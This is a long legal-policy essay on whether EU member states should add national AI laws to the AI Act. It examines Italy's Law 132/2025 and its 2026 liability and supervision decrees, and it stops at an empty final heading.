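# Should EU member states pass national AI laws on top of the AI Act, as Italy did?

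## What the AI Act settles for all member states and what it leaves to them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI by degree of risk. It bans a short list of practices. Its main safety duties apply to "high-risk systems", such as certain medical, hiring or policing tools. Lighter transparency rules apply to some other systems, and separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models that many products are built on. Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system or places it on the market, and fewer on the "deployer", who uses it professionally.

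In October 2025 Italy became the first member state with a comprehensive national AI law, Law 132/2025, and in autumn 2026 the Italian government added two decrees. Whether other states should do the same depends first on how much room the AI Act leaves them. They have little room to regulate how firms build and sell AI, but a good deal more to regulate how police, employers and professionals use it and what happens to people who do harm with it.

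### Why a regulation needs no national copy

The EU legislates mainly through directives, which set a goal that each state must meet through its own laws, and regulations, which bind firms, public bodies and courts directly. The AI Act is a regulation, so an Italian company that sells hiring software would have to comply with it even if Italy had no AI law of its own. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has discouraged national copies of regulations since the 1970s because a copy hides the EU origin of the rule.

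The EU can only legislate where its treaties give it the power. For most of the AI Act, that power comes from Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to replace differing national rules with common ones (harmonisation) so that the internal market works. Article 16, on data protection, supports only the restrictions on certain police uses of AI. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists these uses as remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and individual crime-risk assessment.

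That choice of legal basis matters a lot for national additions, because a law meant to remove differences between national rules fails if states reintroduce them. Recital 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) notes that some states had already begun to explore their own rules, and justifies uniform duties by the risk of a fragmented market. According to Recital 1, states therefore may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation".

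Recital 1's ban on national additions is not binding, because recitals are the preamble of an EU law and only guide its interpretation. Article 1, which is binding, provides for harmonised rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but contains no matching ban. The binding limit on national additions comes from a general principle of EU law, under which national courts must set aside a state rule that departs from a regulation on a point the regulation settles completely. Any dispute over a national clause is therefore about whether the Act has settled that point, and Recital 1 is strong evidence that the Act was meant to settle a great deal.

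Article 114 itself allows narrow exceptions. A state can ask the Commission, the EU's executive, for permission to keep an older, stricter rule on grounds such as public health or public security. The test for a new rule is much harder, because the state needs both new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment and a problem specific to that state. Few AI laws would pass this test, so in practice states depend on the provisions of the Act that allow national rules.

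### The openings, one by one

Article 99 requires member states to legislate on penalties for breaches and sets EU ceilings only for administrative fines. The ceiling for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two figures applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that the 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, extended the duty to set penalties to "any infringement" rather than "infringements".

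Article 99 does not specify whether penalties can include prison. Recital 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), however, mentions penalties "of a criminal nature" that states may lay down under Article 99(1), and adds that nobody may be punished twice for the same conduct. The recital concerns only the Omnibus's new bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent ("nudification" apps) or child sexual abuse material, so it is weak evidence that states may impose criminal penalties for other breaches. But Article 99(1) covers every breach, and it is hard to see why it would permit criminal penalties for some and not others. The clearer limit on states is that any penalty must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

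Under Article 70, each state must also have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks systems on the market and can order corrections or impose fines, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify AI systems. Each state chooses its own authorities, but they must act independently and impartially. The Omnibus has since narrowed what national supervisors oversee. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or another company in its group. The Commission also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, and states cannot use national law to take back supervision of any of these systems.

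The Act leaves states the most room on worker protection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows Article 2(11) unchanged. States may keep or introduce laws "more favourable to workers" on employers' use of AI, and may encourage collective agreements that do the same. The Act already requires employers to inform staff before using a high-risk system at work. A state could go further and require, for example, the works council's consent. Recital 9 is narrower, since it preserves national labour law only where that law is not specific to AI, but the article should prevail because it is binding. Article 2(11) covers only employers' use of AI, so it probably would not allow a state to order software makers to redesign their hiring tools.

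Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, typically by matching their faces against a database. Under Article 5, police may do this in real time in public places for only three purposes: finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, averting an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that authorises it, so the practice is banned entirely in states without one. States may make these laws stricter than the Act and must send them to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them. Article 26(10) also lets states pass stricter rules on searches of recorded footage, for which police generally need approval from a court or comparable authority beforehand or within 48 hours.

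Other clauses preserve existing national powers. Article 2(3) leaves national security to the states, and Article 26(3) preserves "other deployer obligations" in national law. The Omnibus also gives states a new power to allow real-world testing of AI in products that have their own EU safety regimes, if they first adopt a framework for the tests and notify it to the Commission.

The Act also leaves whole fields unharmonised, most clearly general criminal law. Under the Omnibus recitals, conduct covered by the new bans may also be a crime under other law, and victims keep their national remedies for violations of image, privacy and dignity. A state can therefore punish a person who spreads a harmful deepfake, an image, video or voice made or altered with AI so that it passes for a real person's. Copyright is also mostly outside the Act, but it has its own EU directives, and a national law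 that complies with the AI Act can still conflict with them. The professions are a third such field. Italy's rule that lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI governs the professional's conduct towards a client. However, a lawyer who uses an AI system at work is also a deployer under the AI Act, so this field is not fully separate from the Act.

### Where lawyers disagree

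The Act defines AI systems very broadly but imposes heavy duties on only a fraction of them. On a strict reading, it settles the rules for all of them. On that reading, if the Act imposes no duties on a low-risk system, EU lawmakers chose to leave that system free, and a member state may not add duties of its own.

*Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act* (Bokszczanin-Gołaś, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that the Act is a minimum on which states may build, particularly in health care, employment and public administration. It says Italy gave up that freedom by promising in Law 132/2025 to add no duties beyond the Act's. The paper relies on recitals 7 to 10, which give this argument little support. Recital 7 calls for common rules on high-risk systems, and recital 8 for harmonised ones. Recital 9 allows some national laws that limit the use of AI, but only if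 they fall outside the Act's scope or pursue public-interest aims "other than those pursued by this Regulation". None of the four recitals identifies health care or public administration as an area for stricter national rules.

That condition about other aims matters most because the Act's own aims are so wide. Article 1 lists health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. A government that defends a national AI rule as a protection for patients or for democracy therefore invokes an aim the Act already has. A rule to preserve trust between lawyer and client, or to settle who owns a song, is more likely to meet the condition.

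Verfassungsblog's *Italy's Constitutional Gamble* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that states keep substantial discretion over national security, particular sectors and the design of institutions. It calls the result "harmonized fragmentation", meaning a formally single law that differs in substance from state to state. This is a plausible prediction of how the 27 states will behave, but it doesn't show that all those differences are lawful. The Act's text best supports the strict reading for providers and the sale of AI systems, where nearly every duty is uniform. Support is weakest for deployers, because the Act expressly preserves their other obligations under national law. Only the Court of Justice can settle where the line between these two areas lies.

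### Required, permitted and additional measures

In practice, national AI measures fall into three kinds. The Act requires the first kind, such as naming a market surveillance authority, and a state that fails to do so is in breach of EU law. It permits the second, such as a law that forbids police to use live facial recognition even to find a suspect. The third kind adds duties on a point the Act already regulates. For example, a state might require providers of hiring software to obtain a national certificate before selling it. The Act already prescribes how providers must assess such software before sale, so the certificate would be an extra barrier to selling in that state and very likely unlawful.

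Some national measures are hard to classify. Italy's liability decree criminalizes certain safety failures in high-risk AI, which could count either as a penalty that Article 99 requires or as a new duty imposed through a penalty.

Critics often call national additions gold-plating, which means adding duties or penalties beyond what an EU law requires. The term is a criticism of policy, and the additions it describes can be lawful or unlawful. For example, Article 2(11) allows additional worker-protection laws, but a court would probably reject the hypothetical certificate.

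### How the EU checks national drafts

The EU has a procedure for reviewing such rules before they take effect. Directive (EU) 2015/1535 requires member states to notify the Commission, through a system called TRIS, of draft technical rules on products and online services. A national act that only implements an EU law is exempt, but provisions that go beyond that law ("gold-plating") are not. According to the Commission's summary of the case law, a framework law with no legal effect on individuals is not a technical rule. Agrati (2025) identifies technical rules in only two articles of Italy's AI bill, 5 and 23.

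Notification starts a three-month standstill, during which the state may not adopt the draft. The European Commission's *The notification procedure in brief* describes two main ways the Commission or another state can respond. "Comments" are for drafts that seem compatible with EU law but need clarification. The notifying state must take them into account as far as possible, but they do not extend the standstill. A "detailed opinion" is for drafts that may obstruct free movement or conflict with EU legislation. It extends the standstill to four months in total for services and six for products, and the notifying state must explain how it intends to respond. If that state then changes the draft substantially, for instance by widening its scope, it must notify again and a new standstill begins.

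A state that receives a detailed opinion can still adopt its text once the standstill ends, but it risks infringement proceedings by the Commission. The Commission threatened such proceedings when it issued a detailed opinion on Italy's bill in November 2024. It can also go further and block a draft for 12 to 18 months while EU rules on the same subject are under way.

In *CIA Security* (1996), the Court of Justice held that national courts may refuse to apply a technical rule to individuals if the state failed to notify it as required. In *Unilever* (2000), the Court extended this to a contract dispute between two private companies over olive oil. Italy had notified its labelling law but adopted it before the standstill period ended, so the national court had to disregard it. The same sanction applies to online services. The European Commission's case-law collection includes a ruling that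 made an unnotified national law on internet gambling unenforceable against individuals. A company accused of breaking a national AI law could therefore defend itself years later by pointing to a missed notification, even if the rule itself was sensible.

### The Italian texts and the EU dates

- 20 May 2024: the Italian government presents its AI bill to the Senate, according to the Camera dei deputati, the lower house.
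- Summer to December 2024: the TRIS standstill. Burelli, assuming that Italy notified in the summer, puts its earliest end at about December.
- 20 March 2025: the Senate passes the bill at first reading.
- 23 September 2025: the bill becomes Law 132/2025, in force from 10 October 2025.
- 27 July 2026: the Digital Omnibus enters into force. It moves the high-risk duties from their original general start date of 2 August 2026.
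- 30 September 2026: Italy's liability decree (Legislative Decree 160/2026) enters into force. It covers police use of AI and criminal and civil liability.
- 23 October 2026: Italy's supervision decree (Legislative Decree 179/2026) enters into force. It covers authorities, inspections and administrative penalties.
- 2 December 2027: the EU's high-risk duties begin for systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring and policing tools.
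- 2 August 2028: they begin for AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, such as a medical device.

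## The case for national rules, as Italy makes it

Italy's government argues that national AI rules can exist alongside the AI Act without overlapping it. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio sent their bill to the Senate in May 2024. The government's impact analysis, printed in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024), describes a "zero option" under which Italy adds no rules on anything the Act regulates and refers to the Act instead. National rules would cover only tasks the Act leaves to member states, such as choosing authorities, and fields that belong to domestic law, such as the courts, public administration and health care.

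### Gaps in Italian law and early certainty

Italian statutes had mentioned AI since 2018, but only piecemeal, and the government thought they gave citizens and firms no effective remedies. The AI Act could fill only some of these gaps because it mainly regulates products. For example, it prescribes how a company must test diagnostic software, but not whether a doctor may leave the diagnosis to that software. It also doesn't settle what a lawyer must tell a client about using AI, or who owns a song made with it. Members of Parliament from both sides also wanted national rules, and by May 2024 they had tabled 14 bills on AI.

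The government also promised certainty, and expected that a single national law, adopted ahead of the EU's deadlines, would encourage firms to use AI. Only 5% of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, compared with about 8% across the EU. When presenting the bill, Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation, stressed that Italy's government was the first to legislate after the AI Act.

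This promise has held up poorly. The bill spent 16 months in Parliament. In November 2024 the Senate's EU affairs committee called for the government to have three months, rather than twelve, to adopt the decrees adapting Italian law to the Act, because the EU deadline was 2 August 2025. Its opinion appears in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The law missed that deadline by ten weeks, and the decrees followed about a year later. The government also held no public consultation, and its impact analysis does not estimate what compliance would cost firms.

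The argument about gaps is stronger, especially for criminal law. Law 132/2025 made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. It also made the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for other crimes, for instance when AI worsened the consequences. Deceiving people in the exercise of their political rights, such as voting, carries a prison term of one to five years, which the law raises to two to six years if the offender uses AI. Italy was free to do all this. But such deception was already a crime, so the last change fills no gap and only increases the punishment when AI is used.

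### Parental consent for children under 14

Article 4(4) of the law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), requires a parent's consent for children under 14 to access "AI technologies" and for the data processing that follows. Teenagers aged 14 to 17 can consent to the processing themselves if the information they receive is easy to find and understand.

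The part on data adds little to existing law. Article 8 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires parental consent when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to process the child's data. This applies to children under 16, but states can lower the age to as low as 13, and Italy chose 14 in 2018.

The part on access goes further than the GDPR rule, which does not apply if the company relies on another legal ground, such as a contract, or if the product processes no personal data. As worded, the Italian rule applies in both cases. A narrower reading is possible, since the clause refers to the GDPR and belongs to an article on information and data privacy, but the broad reading is more convincing. On the narrow reading, the word "access" would add nothing. The Senate's constitutional affairs committee also described the clause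 as a general condition for access to AI, and the rapporteur, Senator Rosa, presented it in similar terms in September 2025, according to the verbatim record of the final debate (Senato della Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025).

To comply, a chatbot provider would first have to find out how old its users are. If people can use the chatbot without an account, the provider would have to check the age of every visitor from Italy, including adults. For each child under 14, it would then have to identify a parent, perhaps through a linked account, record the parent's consent and let the parent withdraw it. The GDPR requires "reasonable efforts" to verify a parent's consent to data processing. For consent to access, the Italian law sets no standard and no penalty, and it leaves open whether the provider, the school or someone else is responsible. Many providers would probably exclude children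 under 14. The law also leaves "AI technologies" undefined, so read literally, it would cover translation apps, many video games and search engines that use AI.

The access rule is legally weak. It restricts the use of AI systems that the Act leaves unrestricted, in order to protect children's safety and rights, which are already among the Act's aims. EU e-commerce law is another obstacle, because online services are generally regulated by the state where they are established. In *Google Ireland* (2023), the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties on communication platforms established in other member states. Italy would probably face the same problem with a chatbot company based in Dublin. It could still enforce the data part of its rule, because data protection falls outside that e-commerce principle. A common EU age rule would avoid the problem.

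### Health care

Article 7 of Italy's law gives patients the right to know when AI is used in their care, leaves every medical decision to doctors and forbids using AI to restrict access to treatment on discriminatory grounds. The patient's right to know fills a gap in the AI Act. The Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is high-risk because of a use listed in the Act. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, so this duty doesn't cover it. The rule on doctors is also defensible, since the EU treaties leave the organisation of health care to member states.

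Article 7(6) is more doubtful. It requires AI systems in health care to be reliable, regularly checked and updated, which the AI Act and EU medical device law already require of manufacturers. According to committee papers of the Senato della Repubblica, the government told the budget committee that public health bodies would do this as part of their ordinary checks. The clause probably causes no conflict if it means only that hospitals must check the tools they use, but it would if it set an extra product standard.

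Article 8 makes it easier to use patient data for AI research. It covers public bodies, non-profit organisations and research hospitals, as well as private health companies that join their projects. They may reuse health data without fresh consent once they have removed direct identifiers, and a general notice on a website is enough to inform patients. They must notify the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and can start after 30 days unless it blocks them. The original bill also required ethics committee approval, but the Chamber of Deputies removed that condition. Senator Mazzella of the opposition Movimento 5 Stelle objected that patients would lose a prior check and could only complain afterwards.

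Italy could pass Article 8 because the GDPR allows states to authorise the use of health data for a substantial public interest if they provide suitable safeguards. It is debatable whether Italy's safeguards suffice without the ethics committees. The EU will take over part of this regulation anyway through the European Health Data Space, which sets common rules for reusing health data. Most of these rules apply from 2029.

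Article 10 of Italy's law sets up a national AI platform that gives doctors non-binding suggestions, with a budget of €50 million from the country's recovery plan. The platform is a public service rather than a rule for firms, so it raises few problems under the AI Act.

### Work

Under Article 11, employers must tell workers about AI "in the cases and in the manner" that a 1997 decree prescribes. Since 2022 that decree has required employers to disclose the automated systems they use to hire, manage or monitor staff. A 2023 amendment limited the duty to fully automated systems. Article 11 therefore mostly confirms a duty employers already had. The AI Act's duty to inform staff, which applies from December 2027, is wider in one respect because it also covers high-risk systems that only assist a human manager.

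The law also creates an observatory at the labour ministry to study AI's effects on employment, with unpaid members and no new funds. EU law leaves states more freedom in employment than in any other field, but Italy has used very little of it. The law does not ban dismissals by algorithm or give unions a say before an employer introduces AI, though Article 2(11) of the AI Act would allow both.

### The professions

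Under Article 13, lawyers, accountants, engineers and other members of the "intellectual professions" must tell clients about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and complete language. They may use AI only for supporting tasks, and human intellectual work must prevail in the service.

The duty to inform clients is probably the best example of what Italy says it is doing. Its stated purpose is to preserve trust between professional and client, and the AI Act contains no equivalent. The Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with a machine, but it does not require a lawyer to tell a client that a chatbot drafted a contract. The burden is also light, because Italy's law sets no form or deadline for the notice. The Senate's justice committee had suggested requiring a written notice signed by the client, without which the contract would be void, and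 giving clients a right to demand purely human work, but Parliament adopted neither.

The rule limiting AI to supporting tasks is harder to defend. The committee had asked Parliament to explain when human work "prevails", and the final text doesn't. A translator who corrects a machine's draft may have written few of the words but made most of the difficult choices. The limit also applies to all AI, including systems on which the Act imposes no duties. Parliament kept it although the Commission had asked Italy to remove such restrictions. If the aim is trust, the disclosure rule already serves it, since a client who knows about the AI can object or go elsewhere.

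### Copyright

Article 25 adds the word "human" to Italy's definition of protected works. A work made with the help of AI qualifies only if it results from the author's own intellectual effort. The clarification is useful, but EU case law already led to much the same result. Since *Infopaq* (2009), the Court of Justice has tied protection to "the author's own intellectual creation". The Italian text leaves courts to decide the difficult question of how much a person must contribute beyond typing a prompt.

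The same article deals with text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, which AI developers use to train models. It lets developers mine works they can lawfully access, on the conditions already in Italian law. Under those conditions, which come from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, research organisations may mine freely for scientific purposes, while others must respect an author's decision to opt out. Article 26 newly makes breaches of these conditions a criminal copyright offence, which the directive does not forbid. However, a developer can avoid much of the risk by copying the works in another country, so Italian authors may gain little from the new offence.

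### The promise of no new obligations

In Article 3(5) of its AI law, Italy promises to add no obligations beyond the AI Act's for AI systems and general-purpose models. This makes more sense as a promise about how firms design, test and sell those systems and models than as a ban on every new duty connected with AI, which would contradict much of the law. Under that reading, the law can still place duties on doctors, lawyers and employers.

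Even so, some provisions fit badly. The rule on children's access would force providers to change how people sign up. Article 7(6) looks like a product standard. Article 3(3) would have the widest effect, because it requires AI to be explainable and open to human oversight and intervention, whatever its risk. The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. A court would probably rely on Article 3(5) to treat Article 3(3) as a principle that doesn't bind firms directly.

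Article 3(5) gives firms useful but limited protection, because it ranks no higher than the rest of the law and Parliament can depart from it in any later statute. The law's instructions to the government also apply the limit unevenly. Article 16, on training data, repeats that there must be no additional obligations in areas the AI Act covers, but Article 24(3) to (5), the basis for the new crimes in the liability decree, contains no such limit.

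Article 3(4) of the Italian law forbids uses of AI that harm democratic institutions or expose public debate to unlawful interference. Matteo Paolanti, writing for Verfassungsblog, considers this the law's most significant constitutional innovation because it protects democracy itself, while the AI Act focuses on individual rights and the market. He overstates the contrast, since the Act also lists democracy among its aims and classifies AI systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. Paolanti also asks who decides when AI "prejudices" debate, and warns that the rule could become merely symbolic or a tool of government control. Senator Mazzella raised the same objection. For now the rule is more likely to be symbolic, because the law attaches no procedure or penalty to it.

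Paolanti concludes that national AI laws are "both necessary and dangerous": necessary because the Act cannot address every constitutional and sectoral difference, and dangerous because uncoordinated rules could divide the market. The disclosure rule for professionals supports the claim that national laws are necessary. Article 5 of Italy's law supports the claim that they are dangerous, since it encourages public buyers to favour suppliers that process strategic data in Italian data centres. If all 27 states did the same, a supplier might need a data centre in each. Paolanti also criticises the law's division by sector, because one AI system can cut across health, employment and data protection. This criticism is fair for rules about systems but matters less for rules on professional conduct, because a doctor owes the patient the same duty whatever data the software uses.

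### The argument in Parliament

The Chamber of Deputies approved the bill with amendments on 25 June 2025. Besides removing the ethics committees, the Chamber deleted a requirement that AI for public use run on servers in Italy. When the bill returned to the Senate on 17 September, senators could amend only what the Chamber had changed, so they could not amend the articles on employers' duties, the professions and copyright.

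Few senators questioned whether Italy should have its own law. Senator Lombardo of the centrist party Azione came closest, arguing that politicians were trying to regulate AI nationally without understanding it, and that Italy needed an industrial policy instead. Lombardo also said businesses were waiting for the implementing decrees, not for more principles. Senator Enrico Borghi of Italia Viva, also a centrist party, wanted a general framework to bring the EU's rules into Italian law rather than detailed and bureaucratic legislation. Neither argued that the bill breached EU law.

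Most of the opposition wanted the law to do more. Two senators from the centre-left Partito Democratico (PD) criticised the bill. Nicita argued that Italy had failed to use the room to experiment that the AI Act left to states, and Camusso regretted that the bill neglected training and safety at work. The PD also wanted an independent authority in place of government agencies. Movimento 5 Stelle complained that the bill did not ban algorithmic dismissals or let citizens contest automated decisions. The Senate rejected proposals to pay authors whose works train AI, to keep strategic data on Italian servers and to add the labour minister to the committee that coordinates AI policy.

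The sharpest dispute was about money. The majority presented the law as a €1 billion investment, while PD senator Basso said it provided no new money. The text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale largely supports Basso. Article 23 allows up to €1 billion of investment in companies, but from an existing venture capital fund. Article 27 rules out new public spending except €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for pilot projects at the foreign ministry. Without new funds, the two supervisory agencies will find it harder to build the expertise they need.

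The government's representative waived the right to reply to the general debate, and Butti only endorsed the rapporteur's negative opinion on each amendment. Senators from the majority made the case for the law instead. De Priamo, of Meloni's party Fratelli d'Italia, said it strengthened the European rules without making them more burdensome, and blamed Europe's lag behind the United States and China more on low investment than on regulation. Ronzulli of Forza Italia, another governing party, was more critical of the European rules, saying the AI Act's length and bureaucracy were holding back innovation, but still supported the Italian law. The Senate then passed the bill, though the PD, Movimento 5 Stelle, Italia Viva and the green-left alliance AVS declared their opposition.

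## The case against: added duties and a divided single market

Italian senators argued mostly about money and workers' rights. The European Commission raised a more basic objection on 5 November 2024 in C(2024) 7814, its detailed opinion under the TRIS procedure. It said that parts of the bill contradicted or duplicated the AI Act.

The Italian government told senators to take the opinion into account but did not halt the bill. The table compares the Commission's main objections with the law Italy adopted. The objections come from *AI Legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

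| Subject | The Commission's objection | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | The bill defined AI models differently from the Act | Refers to the Act's definitions |
| Patients | Doctors would have to explain more than the fact that they use AI | Requires them to disclose only that fact |
| Labels | A compulsory "AI" mark on artificial content overlapped with the Act | Contains no such mark |
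| Courts | The rules on judges' use of AI did not match the Act | Allows wider use but reserves decisions for judges |
| Public data | "Critical data" should cover only national security | Says "strategic data", without that limit |
| Professions | Limits on AI that is not high-risk should go | Keeps the limits |
| Authorities | Supervisors must be independent | Keeps two government agencies |
| Penalties | Plans for new penalties could duplicate Article 99 | Keeps a broad mandate for new crimes |

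Italy accepted the first four objections and lost little by doing so. The law as published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale now refers to the AI Act for any term it does not define. The bill would also have entitled patients to hear about an AI tool's benefits and the logic behind its decisions. The final law keeps only the right to know that AI is in use, as the doctors' federation FNOMCeO (2025) notes. Italy's 2017 law on informed consent still requires doctors to explain a treatment's benefits and risks.

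Italy's decision to drop its proposed label for AI-generated content mattered most for the single market. The AI Act already has transparency rules for such content, and the label would have required a company that publishes across Europe to make a separate version for Italy.

Italy mostly kept the provisions that reflected a political choice, such as the limits on professionals' use of AI. The change from "critical" to "strategic" data looks cosmetic, since public buyers can still favour suppliers with Italian data centres.

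One argument against national AI bills is that they attract extra duties in parliament. In the same month as the Commission's opinion, Italian senators were discussing an amendment that would have made providers track the sources from which their systems learn, though the final law contains no such duty. This argument is stronger than the case for withdrawing the bill, which Hogan Lovells suggested was Italy's easiest option. Withdrawal would have removed the useful rules along with the conflicts, and Italy would still have needed a law to name its authorities and set penalties.

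### The liability decree and its new crime

Italy used its mandate to create new crimes in the liability decree. The decree's first part is the easiest to defend, because it supplies the national law that police need for live facial recognition. Italy now allows the practice with approval from a judicial authority. According to the explanatory report in the Italian government's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the draft limited each approval to 15 days but allowed renewals. In an emergency, the draft let police start at once if they asked for approval within 24 hours.

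The second part is the hardest test of what a member state may add to the AI Act. It inserts Article 437-bis into Italy's criminal code, directly after an older article on deliberately omitting safeguards against workplace accidents. *Italian firms face ad bans over AI-generated content offences* (Rijo, 2026) describes the text published on 15 September 2026.

People who design, train, produce or sell high-risk systems commit the offence if they fail to adopt the prescribed technical security measures (those suited to preventing malfunctions or alterations) or fail to adopt human oversight measures. Professional users, such as hospital managers, commit it only if they intentionally omit human oversight.

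An omission is a crime only if it endangers life, individual or public safety, or the security of the state. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, a commentary on the draft, reads this as requiring "concrete danger", which means prosecutors must prove that the omission actually put someone at risk, not just that such omissions are generally risky. Rijo's account of the final text mentions only "danger", but the danger must result from the omission, so the same reading is likely.

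This condition makes the offence much narrower than the term "high-risk" suggests. Hiring software is high-risk under the Act, but a biased ranking of applicants rarely endangers anyone's life. The offence will probably matter mainly for medical devices and for systems that help run infrastructure such as power grids.

The omission carries one to five years in prison, or two to eight if it endangers state security. Altering a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if doing so endangers state security. The omission offence also covers gross negligence, which reduces the sentence by only a sixth to a third. A grossly negligent engineer could still receive more than four years.

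Companies face fines of 600 to 1,000 "quotas", the units Italian law uses to fine companies for crimes. A quota is worth €258 to €1,549, so the fine ranges from about €155,000 to €1.55 million. A court can also suspend a company's licences, exclude it from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising, for three months to two years, but it cannot order the company to stop doing business.

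A breach of the AI Act alone does not make the company liable. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that a manager or employee must have committed the offence in the company's interest or to its advantage, for example by saving money on safety checks or launching a product sooner. Rinaldini adds that the company can be liable even if investigators never identify the individual. This matters for AI because many people inside and outside a company may work on one system.

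For a large company, the fine is small compared with the AI Act's maximum fines. The threat of prison for its staff and of exclusion from public contracts probably has more effect.

### Whether EU law permits the offence

The AI Act's instruction to set penalties does not let member states create new safety duties. Italy's law is easier to defend because it refers to "prescribed" measures, and a company that took every measure the Act prescribes has omitted nothing. But the law also requires measures to be suited to preventing malfunctions, so a prosecutor could argue that a company's measures formally met the Act's requirements but were unsuitable in practice. If courts accepted this argument, Italy would have its own product safety standard, enforced by prison sentences.

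Italy has a stronger case for punishing people who tamper with AI systems. The Act regulates those who supply and use AI professionally, and a hacker who sabotages a hospital's software falls under general criminal law. But Italy already punished breaking into or damaging computer systems, so the gap was small. Rinaldini reports that the government presented this clause as a way to catch outside manipulation that the omission offence would miss.

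A company could also be punished twice for the same failure, with an administrative fine under the AI Act and a criminal-law fine. EU law permits two sets of proceedings only under strict conditions, including that the combined penalties remain proportionate. The Commission warned of such overlap in 2024, when it reminded Italy that Article 99 of the AI Act already provides for sanctions.

Law 132/2025 also faces objections under Italian law. Italy's constitution requires Parliament to set principles and criteria when it delegates lawmaking to the government. Picotti, a criminal-law scholar, criticised the law for ordering new offences without clear criteria, and for relying so heavily on criminal law, which should be a last resort. The government's answer, which Rinaldini supports, is that it criminalised only regulatory breaches that endanger life, safety or the state.

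### Easier claims for compensation

The decree also helps people who sue over harm caused by AI. They can ask a court to order access to technical documents and to information on risk management and human oversight. According to Studio Cataldi's *IA*, the judge can count a refusal to obey as evidence for the claimant. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) lists three further advantages: a presumption that a breach caused the harm, the option of a court near the claimant's home, and a direct claim against the defendant's insurer. But the draft did not make insurance compulsory, as NT+ Diritto's *Danni da intelligenza artificiale* (2026) pointed out, so there may be no insurer to sue.

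Compliance with the AI Act protects a company indirectly, because claimants can use the presumption that a breach caused the harm only if they can show a breach. Companies will need good records to defend themselves. Fragala writes in *Italy's AI framework* that they must be able to show with up-to-date documents that their safeguards work. The AI Act will require much of this paperwork for high-risk systems anyway.

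In 2022 the Commission proposed similar rules for the whole EU. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The new Product Liability Directive covers some of the same issues. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Courts can order disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

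That directive generally forbids member states to set stricter or looser rules on the points it covers, but it leaves claims based on fault to national law. Italy's rules are therefore most useful and legally safest in claims against a hospital, an employer or another user of AI. In claims against manufacturers for defective products, they add little and could conflict with the directive. The EU tried to set its own rules on fault and gave up, so Italy's rules are also a fair reply to those who would leave liability to the EU.

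### One medical tool in two countries

Suppose a company in Munich sells certified software that detects bleeding on brain scans, and hospitals in Milan and Hamburg use the same version. To meet a launch date, an engineer skips a required safety test before an update. The updated software classifies a dangerous bleed as harmless. The patient waits hours until a radiologist notices the error, but recovers fully.

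If this happened in Milan, prosecutors could open a case under Article 437-bis even though the patient recovered, because creating a danger is enough. They would have to show that a binding rule required the test, that skipping it created the danger, and that the engineer acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The certificate would not settle the matter, because it would not show that the company had tested the update. The company could also be fined, because it saved time by skipping the test. The radiologist would be safe despite missing the error at first, because an honest mistake is not an intentional omission of oversight. A hospital manager who had told staff to stop checking the software's results would be at much greater legal risk.

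In Hamburg, prosecutors could not charge negligent bodily injury unless the delay had injured the patient. They might instead use Germany's medical device law, which criminalises some conduct that endangers patients without injuring them. German law also allows large fines on companies for offences by their managers. Italy differs mainly in having a specific AI crime that covers omissions, with prison terms of up to five years in a case like this one.

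If the patient had suffered brain damage, the claim against the manufacturer would look similar in both countries once the new product liability rules apply. A claim against the hospital would differ more. The Milan patient could use the decree's rules on documents and causation, while the Hamburg patient would rely on German medical liability law, which has its own presumptions favouring patients.

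The company can sell identical software in both countries without a second certificate. Only its legal risk differs, so Article 437-bis harms the single market less than a national label or product standard would.

### What businesses objected to

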